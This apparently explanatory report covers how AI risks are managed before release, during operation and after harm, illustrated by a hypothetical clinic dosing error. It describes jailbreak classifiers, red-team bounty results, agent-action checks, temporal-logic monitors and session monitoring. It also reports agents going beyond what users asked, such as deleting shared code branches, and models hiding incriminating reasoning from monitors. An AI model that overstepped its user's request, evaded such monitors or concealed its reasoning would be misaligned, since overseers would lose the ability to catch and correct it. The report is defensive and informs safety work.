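# Adjusting AI Systems in Operation and Planning Early for Their Safety

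## What are early planning, real-time adjustment and after-the-fact response?

People who build or run an AI system can manage its risks at three points in time. Early safety planning happens before anyone builds or releases the system, when developers identify hazards, choose safeguards and set rules for decisions they may have to make later. Real-time adjustment means changing, restricting or stopping the system while it runs, soon enough to limit harm in progress. After-the-fact response begins once harm has occurred and includes repairing the harm, investigating it, notifying the people affected and correcting the fault. How much people can still change at each point depends on how developers build and distribute the system.

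### How a model comes into use

A language model is a program that has learned patterns from a very large amount of text and produces new text in reply to a request. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of such a model into six stages, which in practice overlap and repeat.

Developers start by collecting and cleaning the training data, and they can remove some dangerous material at this stage. In the second stage, pre-training, a learning algorithm takes the model through billions or trillions of examples and adjusts its weights when its output is wrong. Weights are numbers that set how strongly the model's internal units act on one another, and together they determine the output for a given input. Pre-training takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, so it is impractical for fixing small faults.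 Post-training, the third stage, takes fewer resources. Developers train the model further on chosen examples, reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they don't. They alternate this training with evaluations, which are systematic tests of what the model can do, where it fails and how someone could misuse it, until the results meet their specification.

In the fourth stage, system integration, developers combine the model with other software to make a system that people can use. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the model GPT-5 from the system ChatGPT, which puts several models behind a chat window and adds content processing and web access. Much of a system's behaviour depends on its system prompt, a text that the model receives before the user's first message. According to *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of system prompts, this text sets the assistant's identity,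 its tools, the format of its answers, and when it should refuse a request or pass it on. These instructions are supposed to take priority over the user's. In an example from *Prompt Governance?* (2026), the system prompt prohibits content about real public figures, so a user who asks for a homework essay about Taylor Swift should get a refusal. Because the system prompt is ordinary text, whoever controls it can rewrite it without changing the model's weights.

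Some AI systems, called agents, use tools such as a web browser or a file system to pursue a goal with little or no human oversight. The software that connects the model to those tools is called scaffolding. People have less time to step in when an agent makes a mistake, because its actions take effect directly, whereas a wrong sentence usually does damage only when a person acts on it.

The fifth stage is deployment, which means putting the system to use. Deployment can be internal, inside the developer's own organisation, or external, for customers and the public. A system in internal use can already do damage while the public still thinks it is unreleased. In the sixth stage, developers monitor the system, collect user reports and issue updates.

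Inference means running an input through a model's trained weights to get an output. It doesn't change the weights, so a user's correction of a chatbot's mistake in one conversation doesn't carry over to the next user.

### Hazard, risk and harm

Product safety defines harm, hazard and risk more strictly than everyday speech does. A common source for these definitions is ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft standards. Harm is injury or other damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can then avoid or limit the harm.

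In a clinic whose staff use an AI assistant to draft prescriptions, the hazard is the assistant's potential to produce a wrong dose. A wrong draft is a hazardous event, and a child who falls ill from the medicine has suffered harm. The risk depends on how many patients the assistant drafts for, how often a draft is wrong, how often somebody notices in time, and how ill a patient becomes when nobody does. A pharmacist who catches half of the wrong drafts lowers the risk considerably but leaves the hazard unchanged.

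ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a safe system can still carry some risk. They call the risk that remains after protective measures are in place "residual risk". Planning before release always leaves some residual risk for the people who run the system to manage.

Usage in AI policy is a little looser. Bengio and colleagues apply "hazard" to any event or activity that could cause harm, so the wrong draft would itself be a hazard. The harms they discuss include fraud and manipulation as well as injury.

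### Two dates for every measure

People have long sorted safety measures by time. In the 1960s William Haddon Jr., who worked on road injuries, arranged their causes in a grid with rows for the time before, during and after a crash. Barnett, Balicer and colleagues (2005), in *A Systematic Analytic Approach to Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Planning*, applied the grid to influenza. They cautioned that a row shows when a measure takes effect, but the planning for every row has to happen before the pandemic begins. In a car, for example, a seat belt works during the crash, but an engineer decides on it years earlier.

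Every measure, then, has a date of decision and a date of effect, and the three ways of managing AI risk differ in both:

- In early safety planning, people decide before release. The effect may come at any time afterwards, or never, if the trouble they planned for does not arise.
- In real-time adjustment, both dates fall while the system is running, sometimes seconds apart.
- In after-the-fact response, people decide once somebody has come to harm. Part of the effect reaches that person, as treatment or compensation, and part reaches later users.

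### A clinic with a wrong dose

In this hypothetical case, a developer sells clinics an assistant that reads a patient's record, looks up the medicine and drafts a prescription. The model runs on the developer's own computers.

Before release, the developer's staff and a clinic's pharmacist list the ways a dose could go wrong: the wrong medicine, an outdated drug guide, a misread body weight. They test the assistant on several hundred sample records, all of which give weight in kilograms. They require a doctor or nurse to approve every draft, and they add a small conventional program that rejects any dose above the adult maximum. They also write a rule that if staff confirm two dosing errors within a day, the pharmacist on duty switches off dose drafting without needing permission.

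Six months later the clinic switches to new records software, which sends body weight in pounds without a unit. A child who weighs 20 kilograms now appears in the record as "44". The right dose is 15 milligrams per kilogram, or 300 milligrams for this child, but the assistant multiplies 15 by 44 and drafts a prescription for 660. The draft passes the automatic check because it is below the adult maximum of 1,000. On Monday evening a busy doctor approves one such prescription, and a child takes the medicine at home.

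On Tuesday morning a nurse sees that the assistant has drafted a dose of 660 milligrams, which seems too high for her small patient. She overrides the draft and reports it. An hour later a second report arrives from another room. The pharmacist confirms both errors and switches off dose drafting. Staff go back to working out doses by hand, while the assistant continues to draft letters and summaries.

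By then the parents of Monday's patient have taken their child to hospital. The clinic treats the overdose as an incident. Its staff search the logs back to the day of the software change, find nineteen children whose doses were calculated from weights in pounds, and call their families. They also send the logs to the developer, whose engineers trace the error to the missing unit. The engineers change the system prompt and the checking program so that the assistant won't draft a dose from a weight without a unit. They also add records in pounds to their tests and set separate limits for children. The clinic then turns dose drafting back on.

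| | What people know | What they can still change | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Doses can go wrong in several ways. Nobody foresees the pounds. | Nearly everything: the training, the checks, whether the assistant drafts doses at all | Nobody yet. The developer pays for the extra work, and the clinic waits for its assistant. |
| Tuesday morning | Two doses were too high. The cause and the number of patients are unknown. | The draft on the screen, the dosing feature, the system prompt, access to the assistant. Retraining would take too long. | Children who have already taken a wrong dose, and any whose prescription nobody has caught. Staff carry the extra work. |
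| The following weeks | The cause, the dates and the names of the patients | Treatment and compensation for those children, and the system for everyone after them | The children and their families. Compensation can move some of the cost to the clinic or the developer. |

Further down the table, more is known about the fault, but there is less chance to protect the first patients from it. This tradeoff alone does not determine how much to spend before release, because planners would also pay to guard against many faults that never appear.

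### Where the categories overlap

The pharmacist's rule was early safety planning when it was written and real-time adjustment when it was carried out. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) combines the two in a plan for cases where risk management before release falls short. In the preparation stage, a developer sets the triggers for action and names the people with authority to act. Monitoring comes next, followed by execution, when those people apply a restriction, from blocking particular users to shutting the model down. In the last stage, the developer repairs the model, restores service and uses the lessons to update its preparations.

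*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points out that policies can specify an intervention beforehand or the person overseeing the system can work it out on the spot. The nurse had no rule about 660 milligrams, but she had her professional judgement and a button, which someone had designed beforehand, that let her override the draft.

Gaube and colleagues also separate real-time oversight, in which a person halts, changes or overrides a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, in which people retrain or redesign the system to prevent later harm. One person can take part in both. A radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report for one patient is exercising real-time oversight, and she starts systemic oversight when she tells the developers about the pattern of errors. The nurse did both when she overrode the draft and reported it.

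The repair is an after-the-fact response for Monday's patient, who gains nothing from it, but it is prevention for the next child with "44" in their record. The corrected assistant is also a new version that the developer has to test before release, so responding to one incident includes early planning for the next.

Whether a measure counts as preventive or reactive depends on which event one counts from. Risk analysts sometimes draw a bowtie diagram, with an unwanted event at the knot, the measures that prevent it on one side and the measures that limit its consequences on the other. The nurse's override is reactive if the event at the knot is the wrong draft, but preventive if it is the overdose.

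Suppose the assistant were an agent that sent prescriptions to the pharmacy by itself. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes a check that runs before an action executes, which can block it, from a check that reads the log afterwards, which can only detect the violation and alert someone. After a prescription has been sent, the alert may protect the patient if someone phones the pharmacy before the parents collect the medicine.

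Acts are easier to classify than devices. The automatic dose limit does not fit a single category, because people chose it before release, it blocks drafts while the assistant runs, and they revised it after the harm.

### Hosted and open-weight models

The developer in the clinic case could repair the assistant for every customer at once because the model was hosted, meaning it ran on computers the developer controlled. Clinics sent requests and received answers, but none had a copy of the weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download and run them.

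Bengio and colleagues use a scale that runs from complete secrecy to complete openness. It begins with models that outsiders cannot access at all, followed by models available in a single application, models that other companies' software can call, and models that customers can also fine-tune while the developer keeps the weights. The last two steps are models whose weights can be downloaded and releases that also include the training data and code. "Open-weight" and "open source" are therefore not quite the same, since many developers publish the weights but not the data or training code.

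*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists what the developer of a hosted model can do after release: update the safety filters, revoke access, monitor use, or shut the system down. A developer who has published the weights can do none of these things to copies other people hold. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two downloadable models, likewise warns that determined attackers could retrain the models to get around their refusals, and that OpenAI could not add safeguards or withdraw access. Websites can remove the download, which deters casual users, but people who have saved a copy keep it. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore limit their plan to models whose access someone upstream still controls.

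If a model's weights are published, stolen or leaked, the developer can no longer shut down the systems that others build with them, according to the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025). The profile advises developers who plan to publish the weights to offer hosted access first, and to release the weights only after enough time has passed without substantial harm.

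Suppose the clinic had run an open-weight model, perhaps to keep patient records on its own computers. Its pharmacist could still have switched off dose drafting on Tuesday, because whoever runs a copy controls it, and the clinic would have had the logs on site. But the developer would not have seen the errors and might not have known which clinics used the model. Another clinic that recorded weights in pounds would have kept drafting overdoses until its staff noticed or someone told them. A hosted model, however, makes clinics dependent on the developer. If the developer withdraws it, every clinic loses it, including those that record weight in kilograms and never had a wrong dose.

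## How can a harmful answer or action be stopped while it is being produced?

The clinic's pharmacist switched off dose drafting on Tuesday, after the first child had already taken a wrong dose. The small program that rejected any dose above the adult maximum worked much faster, because it could block a draft before a doctor received it. Developers of large models run similar checks on requests, answers and the actions of agents. A check has a few seconds at most before the user notices a delay, and the developer pays to run it on every request, though the great majority are harmless. Much of the engineering therefore goes into making checks cheaper to run.

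### Screening the request and the answer

The usual tool is a classifier, a program that scores text for a given kind of harm and flags it if the score passes a threshold. An input classifier scores the request. If it flags the request, the user gets a refusal and the model never starts on an answer. An output classifier scores the answer while the model is still writing it. Language models produce text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, so the classifier can score the unfinished answer every few tokens and stop it partway through. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text.

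Developers need classifiers because training a model to refuse dangerous requests leaves gaps. A jailbreak is a way of presenting a request that gets round this training. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test in which 86% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts succeeded against an unguarded version of the company's Claude model. Adding an input and an output classifier reduced this to 4.4%. The classifiers are named after a "constitution", a plain-language list of what they should allow and block. For example, they should allow recipes for mustard but block recipes for mustard gas. Anthropic had Claude write many sample requests and answers from this list, varied their language and style, and trained the classifiers on them. When a new kind of attack appears, the company can change the list and generate new samples.

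The guarded model needed 23.7% more computing. It also refused 0.38% more of users' ordinary requests, a difference too small to be statistically significant in the sample of 5,000 conversations. In February 2025 Anthropic gave the public a week to try to break the system. The system held for five days, and then four participants got answers to all eight forbidden questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works across the questions. The trial made attacks easier in some ways, because an automatic grader scored attempts immediately and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

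*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's successor to this system. Further tests had exposed a weakness in the old design, in which one classifier received only the request and the other only the answer. Some answers can't be judged without the request. In the clinic, "660 milligrams" is a harmless answer if the question concerned an adult and a dangerous one if it concerned a child of 20 kilograms. The new system therefore used an exchange classifier, which scores the request first and then keeps scoring the growing answer together with the request. This made jailbreaks harder to find, but it took about 50% more computation than the older pair, because a larger model now had to check every answer.

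### Saving the expensive check for suspicious cases

To reduce the computing required, Cunningham and colleagues run two classifiers in sequence, an arrangement known as a cascade. The first, which needs less computing, scores all traffic and passes whatever it flags to the second. Only the second can cause a refusal. A false alarm from the first uses a little extra computing and the user never notices it, so the developer can set the first classifier's threshold low and accept many false alarms.

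The first classifier, which checks every exchange, used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second and passed on roughly 10% of traffic to it. If the first uses 1 unit per exchange and the second uses 3, then for 1,000 exchanges the first uses 1,000 units and the second uses 300, because it checks only 100 of them. The total is 1,300 units, compared with 3,000 if the second classifier checked every exchange. The first classifier accounts for 77% of that total (1,000 / 1,300).

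So most of the remaining computation goes to the first classifier, which checks every exchange. Passing half as many exchanges to the second classifier would save only 150 of the 1,300 units, while halving the computation the first classifier uses would save 500. The complete system used 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier alone, but only part of that saving came from the cascade, since a newer, more efficient version of the second classifier gave a threefold saving on its own.

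### Reading the model's internal activity

A still cheaper check reuses work that the model has already done. To produce each token, a model calculates thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, in one layer after another, and normally discards them. A linear probe is a short formula that turns these numbers into an estimated probability that the exchange is harmful:

p = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

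The a's are the activations at the current token. The w's are weights that the developer sets by training the probe on labelled exchanges, and a positive weight means a high activation counts towards harm. The constant b raises or lowers all the scores. The sum inside the brackets can be any number, and the function σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1, so −3 becomes 0.05, 0 becomes 0.5 and 3 becomes 0.95. In a toy model with three activations of 2, −1 and 3, weights of 0.5, 1 and 0.8, and b = −2, the sum is 1 − 1 + 2.4 − 2 = 0.4, which gives a probability of about 0.60.

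For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, a probe on every layer takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters takes about 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many.

Training a probe is difficult because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to score every token. If two conversations open with the same harmless chemistry question and only one later turns dangerous, ordinary training would pull the score for the shared opening towards 50%, since that opening is labelled "harmful" half the time. Cunningham and colleagues address this by weighting each token's error in proportion to eᶻ, where z is the probe's sum at that token. Tokens in the opening have low sums and hardly count, so the probe can rate them harmless with almost no penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless conversation counts heavily,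 which is appropriate when one flag blocks the rest of the answer. During training they also averaged the sums over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token could not cause a whole exchange to be classed as harmful. Probes they trained without these two steps let more attacks through.

On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, the best probe missed roughly 1.4% of the successful jailbreaks, almost as good as the more compute-intensive classifier. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, and better than combining two separate classifiers, because the probe's mistakes tended to differ from the classifier's. The researchers chose how to weight the two scores using the same exchanges on which they measured success, which slightly inflates the result, although a plain average worked nearly as well. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions.

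In the final system, a probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier. The decision then depends on a weighted sum, 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. If the probe gives 1 and the classifier gives −3, the result is −0.8, or a probability of about 31%, so a classifier score that indicates no harm can outweigh a mildly suspicious probe score. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.

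### How the new classifiers stood up to attack

Recorded attacks test a classifier against known techniques. To look for new ones, Anthropic paid people to attack each version, a practice called red-teaming. Participants received eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and tried to find one strategy that would get detailed answers to all of them. A language model graded each answer against a list of points derived from what an unguarded model would write. An answer counted as a success if it earned at least half the unguarded model's score, and a strategy that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability. Participants attacked some versions for much longer than others, so Cunningham and colleagues compare vulnerabilities per thousand attempts.

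| Version | Model it guarded | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
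| Probe, then probe and classifier together | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and easy to believe, but the gain in robustness is less certain, partly because so few vulnerabilities were found. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. At the cascade's rate, the chance of a result as good as the final version's would be nearly half. The figures are consistent with steady improvement, but they don't establish that the final version is harder to break than the two before it.

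The conditions also changed. The versions guarded three different models, but Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little, at least between the first two versions, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. For the last two versions, Anthropic raised the bounty's top reward to $35,000, gave participants free access, practice questions and grading lists, and replaced four of the eight target questions. These changes should have helped attackers or at least kept them interested. But Anthropic also cut the payments for strategies that worked on only some of the questions, which may have led participants to develop fewer of them, including some that would have counted as high-risk vulnerabilities.

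Universal jailbreaks, the kind that worry Anthropic most, became rarer. Participants found four against the old design, after an average of 27 hours' work by their own estimate, and one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme found one against the cascade, but expert attackers outside it did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Finding none in a bounty programme is therefore weak evidence that a system will withstand specialists. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final version.

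Government testers have found a similar pattern across companies. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced that the time the institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak had grown from minutes to several hours between generations of models. The experts could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. Classifiers of this sort make attacks take more effort, and they may also make successful attacks less useful to the attacker. Two of the techniques that defeated the old design cut Claude Opus 4's score on a test of advanced science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. Cunningham and colleagues point out, though, that such a wide gap between the two techniques suggests attackers could find others that do less damage to the model's abilities.

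The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month in which the final system scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a "shadow", recording what it would have blocked. Anthropic presents this as an 87% fall from the 2025 rate of 0.38%. The fall is about a third when measured against the version of the old design in the table, which refused 0.073%. Both intermediate versions refused less than the final one.

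### Why most flags are false alarms

When harmful exchanges are rare, even a classifier with a false-alarm rate of 0.05% can be wrong most of the times it flags one. Suppose it checks 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and catches 95% of the harmful ones. It correctly flags 95 exchanges and wrongly flags about 5,000, which is 0.05% of the other 9,999,900. About one in 54 of its flags is correct.

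The proportion of correct flags is low mainly because harm is rare. If 10,000 of the 10 million exchanges were harmful, about two thirds of the flags would be correct. When harm is rare, a developer gains more by reducing false alarms than by catching the last few harmful cases. Catching every harmful exchange would add five correct flags to the 95 and barely change the proportion, whereas halving the false-alarm rate would nearly double it. At the earlier system's false-alarm rate of 0.38%, only about one flag in 400 would be correct.

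This arithmetic limits what a developer can reasonably do with a flag. Cutting off each flagged answer on a 1-in-54 chance of harm would annoy 5,000 people per 10 million exchanges, which may be tolerable when the harm in question is a chemical weapon. Closing the account of everyone who triggers a flag would be wrong 53 times out of 54. Having a person look at each flag for three minutes would take about 255 hours. Chemists and biologists probably get more than their share of the false alarms, since the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often.

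### Checking an agent's actions

The same command from an agent can be harmless or damaging, often depending on what the user asked for. Deleting files, for example, is routine in one folder and disastrous in another. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check for this problem in Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. In one case from the company's records, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel copies of a program's code), and it started deleting branches on a shared server, though the user may have meant only those on their own machine.

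The classifier does not check most actions. The agent may freely read files, search text and edit files inside the user's project, because these actions either change nothing or are easy to undo. Commands that could do more damage go to the classifier, a language model that works in two steps. It first answers only yes or no, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it decides to block, it evaluates the command again, this time writing out its reasoning before deciding.

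On 10,000 actions by Anthropic's employees, the quick answer alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second look reduced this to 0.4%. But the second look also raised the share of missed dangers from 6.6% to 17% on a small sample of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated a loosely worded request as consent to something drastic.

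The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because a fluent justification could sway the classifier. It also withholds the contents of files and web pages because they may contain hostile instructions. This makes the classifier somewhat less accurate about facts. For example, if the agent cancels a job on a server, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

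After a block, the session continues. The agent gets the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task, which makes an occasional false alarm tolerable. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, the agent stops and a person takes over. If no person is available, the program shuts down.

### Rules that span many steps

Some rules concern the order of events. If the clinic's assistant sent prescriptions by itself, the clinic would want a doctor to approve each one first. Checking whether the assistant has followed such a rule requires looking at more than one action, and the approval may come hundreds of steps before the prescription is sent.

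Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, found that language models are poor at judging whether a sequence of events follows a rule. They gave models synthetic logs and asked whether one event eventually followed another. Smaller models began to fail when about ten steps separated the two events, and their accuracy fell towards chance as the gap grew. The strongest models could check this simple rule, but their accuracy fell in the same way on a more complex one.

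The remedy uses a language model only to label what has happened at each step, such as "doctor approved" or "prescription sent". A conventional program then applies the rule, which is written in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. The clinic's rule would be "¬sent U approved", meaning that the prescription is not sent until the doctor has approved it. After every step, the program rewrites the rule to state what still has to hold. While the agent is reading records, the rule stays the same. Once the doctor approves, the rule is satisfied and no longer needs checking. If the prescription is sent first, the rule is broken, and no later event can change that.

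In three simulated settings, this method found violations more reliably than language models that judged the logs directly, even when a small model produced the labels. Alamdari and colleagues also prove that its verdicts are correct if every label is correct. This condition would be hard to meet in a clinic, where somebody would have to decide whether "looks fine, go ahead" counts as approval.

A program that reports a broken rule comes too late for the patient, so Alamdari and colleagues add a forecast. Before the agent acts, the monitor has the model generate several possible continuations and works out what share of them would break a rule. If three of five would, the estimated risk is 60%. When the risk passes a threshold, an intervening monitor changes what happens next. They tested three ways to do this:

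- Resampling: the model produces five candidate outputs, and the monitor picks the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- Re-prompting: the monitor adds the unmet part of the rule to the model's instructions, in plain language, and tells the model to check it.
- Substitution: another model's output replaces the original. In the experiments this was the same model with different instructions, which told it to follow the rules and left out the task.

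The agents in these tests planned deliveries, cooked from recipes or carried out school science tasks. For every combination of model and setting, at least one of the three methods reduced violations, and the agents did about as well on their tasks as before. Unlike a refusal, a substitute output lets the work continue. The forecasts require extra compute because the model has to run several times for each step. Alamdari and colleagues also deliberately avoided models so capable that they rarely committed violations, so the benefit for the strongest agents may well be smaller.

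### Asking a person

The oldest check on an agent is to have it ask the user before doing anything risky. In the clinic, a doctor or nurse had to approve every draft, and on Monday evening a busy doctor approved an overdose. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests are harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

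To test how well people check permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for what they thought was an ordinary coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The classifier stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers stopped 6 that the classifier let through. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests.

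The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own code would probably do better. Anthropic was also testing a product it sells. Its figures from real use also suggest that the classifier works better than manual approval, but they are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose which mode to work in, and people with different habits or riskier projects may have chosen differently.

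How often an agent asks for approval, and for what, seems to matter a good deal. Users rejected 39% of the overall plans Claude presented but only 3% of individual commands. Some of the rejections must have been matters of taste, but they show that users read before answering. Anthropic still advises users to review actions themselves when an agent makes important changes to live systems.

### Monitoring whole sessions

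OpenAI has built a larger system that combines several of these checks. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that in March 2026 the company's monitor for coding agents still reviewed sessions after they had ended. Such reviews are useful for investigations but can't stop an action in progress. By August the company had switched to monitoring sessions while they ran.

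OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out the design. Classifiers that work on activations, as the probe does, score every token the model produces. When they flag something, automated investigators take over, starting with those that use the least computing. They examine the agent's actions, any reasoning it has written down and the full sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to disable safeguards. If a serious breach seems likely, the system alerts staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can quickly establish that the alarm is false. OpenAI applies this to training runs and tests in which its more capable models use tools, and to all tool use by GPT-6 Astra, released in September.

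OpenAI's monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing needed to run the models it covers, though the figure varies a lot between kinds of work. Anthropic's classifiers add about 1%. Anthropic's system looks for a narrow set of dangerous topics in conversations, while OpenAI's has to work out whether a long series of actions was authorised, so the figures don't show which is more efficient. Still, 20% is a lot of computing to use continuously, and a developer short of chips will feel some pressure to reduce it.

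OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a similar system that the company runs for customers, which stops activity that may be unauthorised without waiting for staff. In the ChatGPT and Codex applications, the user may then be asked to review the action before the agent continues. When other companies' software calls the model directly, the task ends. OpenAI warned that the system would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks with no obvious connection to security. The request for review depends on the same human attention that failed in Anthropic's experiment. It may work better here, because people are less likely to approve a request without thinking when it is rare and follows an alarm than when it is one of many routine requests.

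### When written reasoning leaves things out

Many current models reason in writing before they answer or act. This text, called the chain of thought, can help a monitor see a purpose that the actions alone don't reveal. For instance, if an agent copies a file, its reasoning may show whether it is making a backup or preparing to send the file elsewhere.

Models' written reasoning is becoming a less complete record. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, acknowledges that this model has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than its predecessor had, and is less likely to include incriminating information. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, has found a similar trend across the field. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes from the institute's tests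 that many of the properties monitors depend on are weakening, some faster than expected. One reason is that models need to write less down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these findings, GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out any working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

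OpenAI replies that the evidence comes largely from tests in which its staff told the model to evade monitoring, and that in other tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. This offers some reassurance about how the model behaves now, but less about what a monitor would catch if a model did misbehave. In a correction to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI concedes that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. The company also told reporters that the model still seems to struggle to hide the reasoning it needs for complex tasks, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). But it called the decline serious and said it would have to strengthen its monitoring, perhaps by making more use of activations.

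Anthropic's check on Claude Code should be less affected by this trend because it never receives the agent's reasoning. It evaluates a command by what the command would do and what the user asked for, so it could still block an agent that concealed its purpose if the action itself broke a rule. But it would miss an agent whose separate steps all looked harmless, and this is where an honest written record of the agent's reasoning would be most useful for monitoring.

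## How is a released model restricted, corrected or withdrawn?

A classifier that blocks a bad answer does not change the model, and some faults get past every check on individual answers and actions. When a fault turns up after release, the developer of a hosted model can act more broadly by restricting what the model does or who may use it, restoring an earlier version, or withdrawing the model entirely.

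### Five kinds of restriction

O'Brien and colleagues call these measures deployment corrections and sort them into five kinds. The last column of the table shows how each kind applies to the clinic's prescription assistant.

| Limit on | What the developer can do | For the prescription assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Block particular people or groups, or keep access only for an approved list | Suspend the clinics whose records give weight in pounds |
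| Frequency | Cap requests per hour, or the number of users or applications | Allow each clinic twenty dose drafts a day, few enough for a pharmacist to check them all |
| Capabilities | Filter outputs, shorten the text the model can take in at once, stop customers fine-tuning it, limit how far it acts by itself | Switch off dose drafting and keep letters and summaries |
| Uses | Ban high-stakes applications, offer only a narrower version, cut off tools such as a web browser | Forbid its use for children's prescriptions |
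| Everything (shutdown) | Remove the model from the market, cut power to its computers, destroy it, or bar its return until outsiders have reviewed it | Withdraw the assistant from every clinic |

Developers can combine these measures and trigger them manually or automatically. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company raises the number of requests that customers may send per hour. Customers then build agents that run for much longer, and somebody uses a set of them in a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit but exempts customers already on an approved list, such as emergency services. It lifts the limit months later, after identifying the culprits.

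A developer that could only shut a model down would probably hesitate to do so on weak evidence, because a shutdown hurts every customer at once. O'Brien and colleagues propose milder measures partly so that a company can take precautions before the evidence is strong.

### Four stages, most of them preparation

Their plan moves from preparation to monitoring, execution and recovery. During preparation, the developer links each danger it can foresee to a trigger and an action. For example, if evidence emerged that someone was using the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, the developer would hold an emergency meeting and then restrict the model to customers whose work is critical to safety. Everyone else would get the previous generation until engineers had fixed the problem. The critical customers also need a fallback, such as conventional software or human staff, in case they lose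 the model too.

O'Brien and colleagues cite Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker on the production line can pull to stop it, as a model of shared authority. In one of their scenarios, the head of the night security team shuts a model down at about five in the morning while the chief executive is asleep, as the written plan allows.

During monitoring, staff gather evidence from repeated tests, user reports and the news. They sort alerts into real incidents, false alarms, and approved activity that looked suspicious, such as the company's own security tests. If an incident is real and serious, staff move to the execution stage, which consists of containment and remediation. Containment limits the spread of the damage, perhaps by disabling one account, and remediation fixes the cause. If a user has already passed a pathogen design from the model to other people, containment has failed for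 that design, but remediation can still stop the model from producing another.

Recovery includes deciding whether to bring the model back, which O'Brien and colleagues would allow only after extensive testing, ideally involving outsiders. It also includes notifying customers, issuing refunds, and reviewing why the original planning missed the danger.

### What developers have used since

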